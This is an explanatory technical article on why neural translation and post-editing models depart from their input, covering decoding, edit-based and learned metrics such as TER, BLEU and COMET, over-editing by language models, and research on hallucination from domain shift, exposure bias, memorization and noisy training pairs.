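# Why neural sequence-to-sequence models depart from their input, and the string-matching penalties used to hold them to it

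## Translation models, drafts and what faithfulness to the input means

Machine translation is the automatic translation of text from one human language into another. Since the mid-2010s, the usual tool for it has been a neural sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads one sequence of words and writes another. These models write fluently, but their translations can omit part of the source sentence, repeat part of it, or add things that aren't in it. The same networks also do automatic post-editing, the correction of a finished machine translation, but they also rewrite passages that were already right. A system is faithful when it keeps to the content of its input and, if the input includes a draft, changes only what needs changing.

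One simple way to make a system more faithful is to lower the scores of words that do not appear in the input while the model is writing. How sensible this penalty is depends on whether the input is a sentence in a foreign language or a draft in the same language as the output.

### How a model writes a sentence

Most translation networks have an encoder, which turns the input sentence into vectors (lists of numbers), and a decoder, which writes the output from left to right, one token at a time. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the decoder as a language model, or next-word predictor, that also depends on the encoded source. At each step, a component called attention weights every input position by its relevance to the next word and passes the decoder a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors. Earlier decoders worked from one fixed-length summary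 of the whole sentence, and their quality fell as sentences grew longer.

A token is often only a piece of a word. Neural models in 2015 typically had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words, so they could not write a rare name or a new compound. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, got round this limit with byte pair encoding, a method from data compression. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair in the training text into a new symbol, for a set number of merges. Frequent words become single tokens, while rare words remain split into several. In the paper's toy example, a vocabulary learnt from "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider" splits the unseen word "lower" into "low" and "er".

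At every step the decoder computes a number, the logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results. With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come out at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each one is the probability of a token given the input and everything the decoder has written so far, and the probability of a whole output y for an input x is their product:

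P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …

Training adjusts the network to make the human translations in its data as probable as possible under this formula. Multiplying many small probabilities is awkward, so systems add their logarithms instead. A log-probability is zero or negative, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the token. Logarithms also make a token's probability easy to adjust. For example, adding −1 to its log-probability multiplies its probability by about 0.37, before any rescaling to make the probabilities sum to one again.

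No system can check every possible sentence to find the most probable one, so all of them search approximately. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step until that token is the end-of-sentence token. An early choice can therefore rule out a more probable sentence. If token A has probability 0.6 and token B 0.4, but the best continuation after A has probability 0.3 and the best after B has 0.9, greedy decoding picks A and finishes with 0.18, when B would have given 0.36. Beam search avoids this mistake by keeping several partial outputs. In the version that *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014) describes, the decoder extends each partial output with every word in the vocabulary, keeps only the best few, and sets an output aside as complete once it ends in the end-of-sentence symbol. A beam of two gave most of the benefit there. *A Survey on Document-level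 Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that a beam of four gives significantly better quality than greedy decoding but reduces speed by 25 to 50 per cent. The decoder usually then chooses the candidate with the best log-probability per word, because every extra word adds a negative number and the raw sum would favour short outputs.

Machine translation now uses large language models as well as encoder-decoder networks. Most of these language models have only a decoder and treat input and output as one continuous text. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), covers prompted language models, both open and proprietary, alongside the participants' own systems. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, the programme of the 2026 conference, lists several entries in which language models work as agents. Large language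 models, like encoder-decoder networks, produce one token at a time from a probability distribution, so a penalty on tokens works for them too if the user can access the probabilities.

### What phrase-based systems kept track of

Phrase-based translation was the leading method before neural networks. The decoder of Koehn, Och and Marcu (2003), in *Statistical Phrase-Based Translation*, cuts the source sentence into short word sequences, looks up a translation for each, and adds the translations to the output from left to right. It keeps a record of which source words it has translated, and accepts a candidate as final only when every source word has been translated. For a four-word sentence, the record starts as 0, 0, 0, 0, changes to 0, 1, 1, 0 after the two middle words are translated, and ends as 1, 1, 1, 1. To rank the candidates, the decoder adds up weighted features. The main ones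 listed in Chatterjee's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Automatic Post-Editing for Machine Translation*, are how well the phrases and the single words translate each other, how plausible the reordering is, and how fluent the result is in the target language. The features can also include smaller terms, such as a word penalty that controls length. Developers tune the weights on a small held-out set of sentences, since reordering matters more between English and German than between English and French.

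The standard encoder-decoder model has no such record of finished words. It stops when it produces the end-of-sentence token, even if part of the input remains untranslated. *Modeling Coverage for Neural Machine Translation* (Tu, Lu and colleagues, 2016), the source of the four-word illustration above, shows a Chinese sentence in which a neural model translated the word for "close" twice and left out the word for "be forced to". A phrase-based decoder could translate a word badly, but it could not skip the word or translate it twice. The other half of the old design, the sum of weighted features, proved easy to bring back. The post-editing penalty of 2016 is another such feature, added to a sum whose other members are neural models.

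### A draft and its correction

Automatic post-editing takes the output of a machine translation system, the draft, and tries to correct it before a person sees it. Its main use, in Chatterjee's account, is with translation systems that the user cannot retrain, such as a commercial service. A system of that kind makes the same mistake every time it meets the same input, and human editors have to correct it every time. Their corrections are also the training data. Each example is a triplet of the source sentence, the draft, and the human post-edit of that draft. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz (2017), in *An Exploration of Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Architectures for Automatic Post-Editing*, print this one, from software documentation:

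| Part of the triplet | Text |
|---|---|
| Source | Select a shortcut set in the Set menu . |
| Draft | Wählen Sie einen Tastaturbefehlssatz im Menü festlegen . |
| Human post-edit | Wählen Sie einen Tastaturbefehlssatz im Menü " Satz . " |

"Set" is the name of a menu here. The translation system rendered it as the verb "festlegen" (to set or specify), which makes no sense at the end of this sentence. The human editor replaced the verb with the noun "Satz" in quotation marks and changed nothing else.

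Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz ran several neural post-editors on this draft. Those that received only the draft all replaced "festlegen" with "aus", a particle that belongs to the German verb for "select". The result is correct German for "Select a shortcut set in the menu", but it omits the menu's name. The two post-editors that also received the English source restored "Satz", and one reproduced the human version exactly. A post-editor therefore does best with both inputs, and it usually predicts each token from the source, the draft and the tokens it has already generated. *Confident but Wrong* (Wijesiri, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses this formulation for both encoder-decoder and decoder-only models.

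### Scoring with TER and BLEU

Two automatic scores dominate the post-editing literature. One is translation edit rate (TER), from *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006). TER is the smallest number of edits that turns an output into the reference, divided by the number of words in the reference, or by the average number if there are several references. An edit inserts, deletes or substitutes one word, or shifts a run of adjacent words. Each edit counts as one, however far a shift goes, and punctuation marks count as words. Finding the exact minimum with shifts would take too long, so the software searches for useful shifts greedily and then computes the remaining edits exactly.

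Turning the draft in the table into the human post-edit takes three edits: replace "festlegen" with "Satz", insert a quotation mark before it, and add another at the end. The post-edit has ten tokens, so the TER is 3/10, or 30 on the usual scale of edits per 100 reference words. The version with "aus" also needs three edits and scores 30, so TER rates a sentence with a nonsensical verb and a grammatical sentence that omits the menu's name as equally good.

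BLEU counts matches instead of edits. It takes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, then the same share for runs of two, three and four words, and combines the four by their geometric mean. No run earns credit more often than it occurs in the reference, and an output shorter than the reference loses points through a brevity penalty. For the draft in the table the shares are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5. Their geometric mean is 0.71, and the brevity penalty of 0.78 brings the result to 0.55, or 55 out of 100. The "aus" version gets 55 too. (In practice BLEU is a score for a whole test set, and values for single sentences are unreliable.)

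Snover and colleagues knew that TER takes no account of meaning. In one of their examples, a translation puts "this week" at the front of the sentence, writes "the Saudis" for "Saudi Arabia" and omits "American". It reads well and means nearly the same as the reference, but it needs four edits for thirteen words, a TER of 31%. They therefore had a fluent speaker edit the system's output, with as few changes as possible, until it was fluent and had the right meaning, and then counted the edits needed to reach this new reference. On 100 Arabic sentences from each of two systems, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% with four ordinary references to 33.5%. So roughly a third of the edits had come from the wording of the references rather than from translation errors.

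Post-editing research gets references of this kind with almost no extra effort, because a human post-edit is made by correcting the draft and so stays close to it. *Log-linear Combinations of Monolingual and Bilingual Neural Machine Translation Models* (Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz, 2016) reports that the uncorrected drafts in the 2016 WMT test set score 24.76 TER and 62.11 BLEU. Any post-editing system has to beat these scores to justify its use, since a system that changes nothing would match them.

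### Faithfulness to a source and faithfulness to a draft

A translation must keep the meaning of the source while replacing nearly all of its words. Of the ten tokens in the German post-edit above, only the full stop occurs in the English source. The words that stay the same between languages are mostly names, numbers and codes, and names stay the same only where the two languages share an alphabet. When Sennrich and colleagues looked at 100 rare tokens in German training text, they found 21 names, one number and one computer-language identifier. Compounds made up more than half of the rest, and even words with a common origin differed in form, such as English "emancipate" and German "emanzipieren". A penalty on every output word that is not in the source would therefore penalize correct translation.

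Like a translation, a post-edit should preserve the meaning of the source, but it should also keep most of the draft's words. Seven of the ten tokens in the human post-edit occur in the draft. Comparing strings is therefore useful, since a post-editor that produces many words absent from the draft is probably rewriting it. The comparison is also easy because the draft and output are in the same language. Junczys-Dowmunt and Grundkiewicz's 2016 system used one set of subword units for German drafts and post-edits, so the same word splits into the same tokens in both.

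String matching is still a crude guide. In the menu example, the draft contains the one word that had to be removed, "festlegen", but not its replacement, "Satz". A penalty on new words discourages right corrections as well as wrong ones, so it can only work if a well-supported correction can overcome it. An outright ban on new words would have excluded "Satz".

An output can also depart from the draft and still be a good sentence. Chatterjee illustrates over-editing (the thesis calls it over-correction) with the English sentence "All values, even primitive values, are objects." The German draft opens with "alle Werte", which does not fit the construction "handelt es sich um" that follows. The human editor kept the construction and fixed the opening by adding the preposition "Bei" and changing three word endings. The automatic post-editor kept the opening and replaced the construction with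 "sind" ("are"). The draft is four edits away from the thirteen-token reference and the automatic version is eight, so TER doubles from 31 to 62. Unlike the draft, though, the automatic version is grammatical German with the right meaning. The score here measures distance from one editor's choices, and a reader who doesn't care whether the draft is preserved might well prefer the automatic version despite its worse score.

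Human editors also sometimes change text that contains no errors. Wijesiri and colleagues worked with English–Sinhala data whose professional editors were allowed to make stylistic changes. They had a language model classify 200 of the post-edits of literary text, and it labelled 49.5 per cent purely stylistic. Three native speakers checked its categories on a sample of 100 and agreed with one another fairly well (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.70). A post-editing system that left all those sentences unchanged would be faithful to the draft in the strict sense, but every change the human had made would still worsen its TER score.

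How closely a post-editor should follow the draft also depends on the draft's quality. In the same data, Google Translate's drafts of news text have a TER of 7.93 against the human post-edits, while drafts of other material by NLLB-1.3B, a weaker open model, have a TER of 59.19. A post-editor should keep most of the wording in the news drafts, but doing the same with the weaker drafts would preserve many mistakes.

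## Measuring how far an output has moved from its input

A developer can start by computing TER between a post-editing model's output and the draft it was given, which measures how much of the draft the model changed. The changes helped if the output has a lower TER against the human post-edit than the draft does.

In the menu example, the post-editors that wrote "aus" for "festlegen" made one edit to an eight-token draft, a TER of 12.5 against the draft. Their TER against the human post-edit stayed at 30, so the edit brought the text no closer to the human version. Each edit can bring a text at most one edit closer to the reference. If a post-editor makes forty edits across a document and ends up only five edits closer to the reference, most of its edits either changed wording the human had kept or replaced one mismatch with another.

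As Chatterjee's sentence about values and objects showed, these two distances cannot separate over-editing from harmless paraphrase. Only a reader can do that.

An average over a test set can also stay the same when many sentences change, so the next step is to count how many sentences the system modified, and for how many of those the TER against the reference fell, rose or stayed the same. Suppose two post-editing systems each process 1,000 sentences, and each improves 50 more than it worsens. The first modified 70, improving 60 and worsening 10. The second modified 900, improving 450, worsening 400 and leaving the score of 50 unchanged. A user could accept most of the first system's changes without checking them, but would have to check all of the second's.

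### Words kept and words added

Word overlap measures added and lost words separately, whereas TER combines all kinds of edit into one total. Overlap precision is the share of output words that occur in the input, and overlap recall is the share of input words that remain in the output. A word that occurs once in the input should count only once, as in BLEU, or an output that repeated a single input word ten times would have perfect precision. Neither figure requires a reference, so a developer can compute both on text that no human has edited.

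Take the draft "the valve must not be opened" and two possible outputs:

| Output | Precision | Recall | TER against the draft | Keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the valve must be opened" | 5/5 | 5/6 | 17 | No |
| B: "do not open the valve" | 3/5 | 3/6 | 67 | Yes |

Output A drops one word and becomes an instruction to open a valve that must stay shut. Output B gives the right instruction in different words but scores much worse than A on all three string measures. Matching word stems, so that "open" counts as "opened", would raise B's precision to 4/5, still below A's. Overlap also ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" match perfectly.

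A string-matching penalty has the same weakness. With this draft as its input, it penalizes output B for "do" and "open" but does not penalize output A, because leaving out "not" adds no new word. The penalty also acts directly on the words used to calculate precision, so a rise in precision after a developer switches it on is expected and does not show that the output has become more faithful.

The precision of human post-edits of similar drafts is a better target than a precision of 1. In the menu example, the human post-edit has a precision of 7/10 against the draft, while the version with "aus", which loses the menu's name, has a higher precision of 7/8. If human editors keep nine-tenths of the words in a system's drafts and the automatic post-editor keeps six-tenths, it is probably rewriting them. Overlap is also good for finding missing numbers, part codes and names, which are usually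 real errors. Between a source and its translation, overlap is useful for little else, although narrower counts of copied words can show where a translation model has left text untranslated. To test whether the model used the source at all, which overlap cannot show, one has to alter the source and see whether the output changes.

### COMET gain and the Gain-to-Edit Ratio

Recent evaluations rely on learned scores because comparing strings is a poor way to measure meaning. COMET is a family of neural networks that predict how people would rate a translation. COMET-22 takes the source, the translation and a reference as input. COMETKiwi takes only the source and the translation, so it works where no reference exists.

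For its 2025 error-correction task, WMT (2025) asked for corrected translations "with as few changes as possible" and defined two measures:

COMET gain = COMET(source, post-edit) − COMET(source, draft)

Gain-to-Edit Ratio = COMET gain / TER(post-edit, draft)

Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) report the results, scored with COMETKiwi, in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*. They ranked the systems by the gain and used the ratio as a secondary measure, so the ranking did not account for how much each system had changed the drafts. Four of the six submissions had a negative average gain, which is worse than the zero gain from returning every draft unchanged.

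The two measures can favour different systems. On English–Icelandic, the overall winner, which retranslates the source, gained 0.037 with a ratio of 0.027. A system prompted only to correct errors gained 0.027, but its ratio of 0.063 was the highest for that language pair. If the organisers divided average gain by average TER, the winner made roughly 1.4 edits per word of draft and the other system roughly 0.4.

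The gain rewards any rise in estimated quality and does not penalize editing. A system can therefore raise it by discarding the draft and starting again, or by generating many candidates and keeping the one that COMET scores highest, whether or not readers would agree that it is better. A more serious problem for faithfulness is that COMETKiwi and similar networks often give high scores to translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. A post-editor that added such text could therefore increase its gain. Lavie and colleagues describe CoDrift, a set of 3,326 test items aimed at this known failure.

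Whether a post-editor seems to help can depend on the version of COMET used. *Diagnose, Then Repair* (2026) reports COMET and COMETKiwi scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for the same post-edits by Gemma 3 4B, a small open language model. For English–German, the post-edits gained 1.90 points on COMET and lost 0.23 on COMETKiwi. For English–Chinese, they gained 3.32 and lost 1.78. The larger Gemma 3 27B gained on both scores in both language pairs, which is more convincing evidence of improvement than a gain on either score alone.

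Small gains need caution too. From comparisons of translation systems, Lavie and colleagues estimate that a COMETKiwi difference of 0.0046 is probably statistically significant. For an 80 per cent chance that human ratings would confirm a difference, however, it has to reach 0.048. The winner's average gain in the correction task was 0.020. That is probably a real difference in the score, but not one that human judges could be relied on to notice. (The thresholds come from comparing separate systems, so they may not carry over exactly to a draft and its own correction.)

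The Gain-to-Edit Ratio does penalise editing, but a post-editor can raise its score by making only the safest correction. On a twenty-word draft with several errors, a post-editor that changes one word and gains 0.005 scores 0.005/0.05, or 0.10. Another that changes ten words and gains 0.04 scores 0.04/0.5, or 0.08. The first scores higher, although it leaves the reader with the worse translation.

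When quality falls, heavier editing improves the ratio. A loss of 0.02 gives −0.20 if the post-editor changed a tenth of the words and −0.04 if it changed half of them. Similarly, in the 2025 results, the submission with the worst average gain, −0.011, had a ratio of −0.007, while another that lost only 0.006 had a ratio of −0.033. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret unless the gain is positive.

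The ratio is also undefined for an unchanged sentence, where both the gain and the TER are zero. Farooq and Kanojia (2026), in *Quality-Aware Self-Correcting Speech Translation on an Edge Device*, compute it for each sentence and leave out the unchanged ones. If a quality estimator gives the first translation a low score, their English-to-Spanish system generates several alternatives and picks the one most similar to the rest. With ten alternatives, it changed 580 of 1,012 test sentences. The mean ratio over those sentences was −0.0019 and the median was +0.0048, so the corrections seem to help by the median but not by the mean.

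Farooq and Kanojia prefer the median and attribute the negative mean to large edits that gained little. But such edits give a ratio close to zero, so sentences that lost quality after a small edit are a more likely cause. It is safer to report the gain, the TER against the draft and the number of changed sentences separately.

### How language models behave as editors

Before a post-editor can make a good correction, it has to decide whether the segment needs one. *LangMark* (2025) measures this decision on a dataset of 206,983 triplets from English into seven languages. The texts are marketing documents from the software company Smartsheet, and the drafts come from a translation system built for that company, so they are hard to improve. The two measures are:

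Recall = segments that both the human and the model changed / segments that the human changed

Precision = segments that both the human and the model changed / segments that the model changed

Neither formula measures whether the model's edit was correct. Replacing "festlegen" with "aus" would get full credit because the human had changed that sentence too. A model that edited every segment would have a recall of 1, and its precision would equal the share of segments the human had edited. The measures are useful for describing how an editor behaves, but they should be reported with a quality score.

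When *LangMark* compared models by TER against human post-edits, the models that edited more conservatively did better. Each model received twenty similar source segments with their human post-edits as examples. Among the 2024 models, GPT-4o had high precision and low recall, and it reduced TER in six of the seven languages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more of the segments that needed editing but also changed many that did not, and its TER was worse than the unedited drafts' in all seven. For Italian, TER was 14.61 for the drafts, 14.25 for GPT-4o's versions and 20.57 for Claude's. Even the models that edited most made fewer edits than the human linguists.

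A 2026 comparison found language models editing far more often than people. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2026), in *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation*, gave six open-weight models English texts with professional human translations in 54 languages and asked them to post-edit the translations if necessary. They ran most of the models both with and without a reasoning step. Among drafts that an automatic metric had passed as good, human post-editors altered 52.2 per cent and left the rest alone. The models left between 1 and 8 per cent unchanged. The shares varied with the type of text, as these figures for the human editors and two of the models (with reasoning on) show:

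| Drafts left unchanged (%) | Social media | Literary | Speech transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human post-editors | 59.4 | 40.6 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | 10.2 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 3.4 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

Several differences could explain why the two comparisons disagree. The *LangMark* prompt included a note that a translation might need no changes, and twenty examples of what the client's editors preferred. *LangMark*'s English segments are also short, averaging about 16 tokens, whereas some in the 2026 comparison are whole paragraphs, which count as changed if a single comma is altered. The share of drafts left unchanged is therefore comparable only between editors who worked on the same segments. In the 2026 study, models and people worked on the same segments, and the models still edited far more.

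Marmonier and colleagues scored the results with MetricX-24, a learned metric that estimates errors from 0 (best) to 25, and changing nearly everything sometimes improved the text by this measure. The original human translations averaged 3.015. Gemma-4 31B lowered this to 2.762 with reasoning and 2.898 without, while the other eight model set-ups raised it, in the worst case to 5.728. The share of drafts a model alters therefore measures only how readily it edits, and a separate quality score is needed to judge whether the edits help.

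Marmonier and colleagues also used this comparison to examine which drafts each editor chose to revise. They gave every draft a literality score from 0 (freest) to 1 (most literal), based on features such as how many words align one to one with the source and how similar the grammar is. People were slightly more likely to revise literal drafts, with a correlation of +0.03. Every model was slightly more likely to revise freer drafts, with correlations between −0.07 and −0.11. Marmonier and colleagues call this an inversion of human priorities, a strong description for such small correlations. With around 40,000 drafts per editor, even a tiny correlation is statistically significant, but literality explains only about a tenth of one per cent of the variation in the human decisions and at most about one per cent in the models'. The models' correlations also depend on the small number of drafts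 they left unrevised.

When they did edit, most of the models usually made the text freer, as the human editors did. Of the human edits, 44.2 per cent reduced literality, 29.1 per cent increased it, and the rest barely affected it. Freer wording overlaps less with the draft, so a post-editor that usually makes text freer will score badly on every overlap measure.

WMT (2026) now tests the decision to edit or leave alone separately. Its evaluation campaign lists no error-correction task but has a new task in which systems only have to say whether a translation is free of errors. A segment counts as error-free if human annotators gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors in it. The main measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, runs from −1 to 1 and gives no credit for putting every segment in the same class. One of the baselines labels every segment as containing errors, much as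 the models in the 2026 comparison treated nearly every draft as needing an edit.

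## Why encoder-decoder models lose contact with their input

An encoder-decoder model keeps no record of which source words it has translated, so the source affects the output only through the token probabilities. When these probabilities barely depend on the source, fluent text about something else can score as well as a translation.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English model on medical text and then gave it sentences from other fields. The model translated "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") as "Do not pass it." A verse of the Koran that tells believers not to listen to those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", the kind of warning found in medicine leaflets. They call an output a hallucination if it is at least partly fluent but its content is unrelated to the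 source.

### Source and prefix shares

The decoder predicts each token from the source and the prefix, the part of the translation it has already written. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, measured how much each contributes to a prediction. Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the logit of the most probable token, treats it as a total of 1, and distributes that total backwards through the network. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit holds 0.6 and its three inputs contribute 2, 1 and −1, the first input receives 0.4, the second 0.2 and the third nothing.

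The total stays constant all the way back to the input tokens, so at every step t:

R_t(source) + R_t(prefix) = 1

At the first step there is no prefix, so the source share is 1. The shares measure only influence, so a model can have a high source share and still mistranslate the source.

Voita and colleagues averaged the shares over 1,000 English–French sentence pairs of equal length. The source share fell as the output grew longer. They had expected this because a longer prefix leaves less doubt about which source words to translate next, and the model has to do more to keep the sentence fluent. The share dropped sharply at the end-of-sentence token. The model therefore relies on the source less when deciding whether to stop than when making other decisions, even though stopping early leaves the rest of the source untranslated.

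They then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated sentence. The source share was much lower at every position, even when the random prefix was a single token. When the prefix came from the model's own translation, the source share was higher than with a human translation, perhaps because machine translations use simpler wording and word order. So the model's own prefix doesn't reduce the influence of the source while it follows the source, but one wrong word can be enough to weaken that influence on the next word.

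As the training set grew from 1 million to 30 million sentence pairs, the source share generally rose, and the source contributions became concentrated on fewer tokens. But the share does not rise steadily within a single training run. In the model trained on 1 million pairs, it fell, then rose, then changed direction again slightly.

### Exposure bias

The usual training method, teacher forcing, gives the decoder the earlier words of the human translation at every step and trains it to predict the next one. After training, the decoder receives its own earlier words instead, some of which may be wrong. This mismatch is called exposure bias. A model trained only on correct prefixes may rely on them too much, so that one mistake leads to others.

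Wang and Sennrich tested this explanation with minimum risk training, in which the model generates translations itself and learns from their quality. The method minimizes the expected loss, or risk:

Risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) × Δ(ỹ, y)

Here x is the source, y is the human translation, ỹ is a translation by the model, and Δ is the loss, which Wang and Sennrich set to 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. The sum should cover every possible translation, but they sampled four candidates for each source sentence and rescaled their probabilities to add up to one. Suppose two candidates have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and losses 0.9 and 0.3. The risk is 0.54 + 0.12, or 0.66. If training swaps the two probabilities, the risk falls to 0.36 + 0.18, or 0.54, so training moves probability towards the better candidate. The model also generates the prefixes during this training, as it does in later use, which removes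 the mismatch between the two.

They trained models on medical text in the standard way, then continued with minimum risk training. The test sentences came from medicine and four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Two native German speakers judged fluency and adequacy, with 500 outputs per system from the unfamiliar domains. Some of the models also used label smoothing, which trains a model to give every token a little probability instead of giving all of it to the correct one.

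| Training | Hallucinations, other domains | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, medical | BLEU, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35% | 9.7 | 2% | 58.3 |
| Standard, then minimum risk | 29% | 10.2 | not measured | 58.4 |
| Label smoothing | 33% | 11.2 | 1% | 58.9 |
| Label smoothing, then minimum risk | 26% | 12.0 | not measured | 58.8 |

Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations in unfamiliar domains and barely changed BLEU on medical text. The change of domain had a far larger effect, raising the hallucination rate from 1 or 2 per cent to about a third. Exposure bias is therefore at most a partial cause of hallucination, and it matters mainly when the input is unfamiliar.

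Even that fifth may not all be due to exposure bias. Minimum risk training changes the prefixes the model sees in training, and also what it learns to maximize. A hallucination gets a BLEU score close to zero, so the new objective penalizes it directly, whatever the prefix.

An experiment by Voita and colleagues helps separate the two effects. During otherwise standard training, they replaced 10 per cent of the words in the human translations with random words, so that the decoder had to work with imperfect prefixes. This raised the source share. When they replaced source words instead, the share did not rise, and after a random prefix it fell. Minimum risk training still gave the highest source share after random prefixes. These results support the exposure-bias explanation, although Voita and colleagues measured source shares, not hallucinations.

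To study how hallucinations remain candidates during decoding, Wang and Sennrich also took source sentences from the unfamiliar domains and compared the probabilities the model gave to each token of the correct translation and of a random medical sentence of the same length. The standard model clearly preferred the correct translation only in the first few tokens, and after that gave both sentences about the same probability. Minimum risk training widened the gap at later positions, so a hallucination's score fell a little further behind at every step. On medical input, the model preferred the correct translation much more strongly in the first few tokens, so a hallucination is unlikely to remain a candidate after them.

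This pattern explains why a more thorough search can make translations worse. Suppose a correct translation has ten tokens, each with probability 0.3, while a hallucination has two tokens with probability 0.1 followed by eight with probability 0.4. Greedy decoding picks the more probable first token and so never reaches the hallucination. A wide beam may keep both, and the hallucination then ends with the higher total probability, 6.6 in a million against 5.9. In the experiment with label smoothing, hallucinations in unfamiliar domains rose from 27 per cent with a beam of one to 33 per cent with a beam of four and 39 per cent with a beam of fifty. After minimum risk training, the figures were 24, 26 and 32 per cent. Because the search found outputs that the model scored highly, preventing these hallucinations requires changing the score, either by training the model differently or by adding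 a term to the score during decoding.

### Unfamiliar words

It is less clear why an unfamiliar domain has such a large effect. In *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022) looked for the part of the network that fails. They trained an English–German model on standard WMT data, had it translate TED talks, and selected the 652 of 7,883 outputs that shared almost no words with the human translation. They then froze the network and trained a small classifier to predict the German words from the vectors at each layer.

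Most of the gap in the classifier's accuracy between the whole test set and the selected sentences was already present in the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the encoder adds context. With the embeddings, its accuracy was 39.0 per cent on the whole test set and 28.6 per cent on the selected sentences. After all six encoder layers, the figures were 43.4 and 31.5 per cent. The gap in the embeddings fits the effect of domain, since a model has few chances to learn good vectors for words that are rare in its training text.

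Yan and colleagues also blame cross-attention, the part of the decoder that draws on the source. At the fifth of the six decoder layers, accuracy was 11.3 points lower on the selected sentences than on the whole test set. Removing that layer's self-attention, which draws on the prefix, left the gap almost unchanged at 11.6 points. Removing its cross-attention reduced the gap to 1.8 points, but also cut accuracy on the whole test set from 59.0 to 23.3 per cent. Part of the gap may have disappeared because the layer could no longer predict much.

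Their method of selecting hallucinations is also rough. On a second collection of texts, it selected 34 per cent of subtitles but only 6 per cent of legal sentences. Some of those subtitles were probably correct but free translations, because a good translation of a short line of dialogue can easily share no words with the reference.

### Memorized sentences and the perturbation test

Hallucinations also occur on sentences from the training data itself, if someone alters them slightly. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used this to test whether memorization makes a model fragile. Their perturbation test works as follows:

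1. Translate a training sentence and compare the result with the human translation, using a version of BLEU that counts only single words and pairs. Keep the sentence if the score is above 0.09 on a scale of 0 to 1, which excludes sentences that the model could not translate in the first place.
2. Put a common word at the beginning of the source sentence and translate it again. Do this for each of 30 words, drawn at random from the 100 most common.
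3. Compare each new translation with the first one. If the score is below 0.01, the two have almost nothing in common, and the new translation counts as a hallucination.

To find memorized sentences, researchers trained ten German–English models, each on a different random selection of about 101,000 of the 160,000 sentence pairs in a set of TED talks. A pair's memorization value is the average quality of its translations by models trained on it, minus the average for models that were not. They measured quality with chrF, which counts the character sequences that an output shares with the reference translation. A high value means that a model translates the sentence well only if it has trained on that pair.

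Of the 100 most memorized sentences, as measured by chrF, 51 produced at least one hallucination, for a total of 431. A random sample of 100 sentences from the rest of the training data produced only one hallucination. The size of this gap depends on the measure of memorization. With BLEU, the counts were 42 and 2, and with exact matches to the reference, they were 8 and 4.

Raunak and colleagues explain the result with a theory from work on image and other classifiers, that a model has to memorize rare kinds of examples to do well on them. The most memorized sentences were unusual. One consisted of the word "gobble" four times, another alternated "move" and "no", and a third was a list of sums. Their strangeness makes the cause harder to identify, because such sentences might be fragile for reasons other than memorization. For example, a translation that repeats a single word loses nearly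 all its overlap when that word changes.

### Wrong translations in the training data

Developers collect much of their training text from the web with automatic tools, which sometimes pair a sentence with something that is not its translation. To test the effect of such errors, Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 wrong pairs, in four different patterns, to the 160,000 TED pairs. The added pairs made up about 12 per cent of the combined set. The researchers then inspected each model's translations of the same 21 German sentences.

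| Wrong pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences |
|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations |
| 21,000 different sources, each with a different wrong translation | 7 hallucinations, none of them repetitive |
| 21,000 different sources sharing 21 wrong translations | 9 hallucinations, of which 8 copied a training translation word for word |
| 21 sources, each appearing 1,000 times with a different wrong translation every time | 16 repetitive hallucinations |
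| 21 sources, each appearing 1,000 times with the same wrong translation | All 21 wrong translations reproduced exactly |

Raunak and colleagues distinguish two kinds of hallucination. A detached hallucination is fluent but unrelated to the source. In one of their examples, a German sentence about the need for rigorous inspections was translated as a speech beginning "blood alone moves the wheel of history". An oscillatory hallucination repeats sequences of words. A sentence about the production of 30 million pizzas, for example, became a string of phrases about "the us" that kept repeating "has been in the".

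The oscillatory kind appeared mainly where one source had many different wrong translations. The decoder learns from such data that the source does not determine the output. The detached copies came from data in which many sources shared a few wrong translations, so the model learned to produce the same sentence for very different inputs.

For the two patterns in the last rows of the table, the training data contained the 21 test sentences with wrong translations. For the other two patterns, the test sentences were not in the training data, although they came from the same text collection as the wrong pairs. Wrong pairs can therefore cause hallucinations on sentences that the model has never seen.

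The first three patterns produced 3, 2 and 10 hallucinations in the English–German direction. The effects were weaker, but oscillation again dominated when one source had many wrong translations. The samples are too small to estimate rates precisely.

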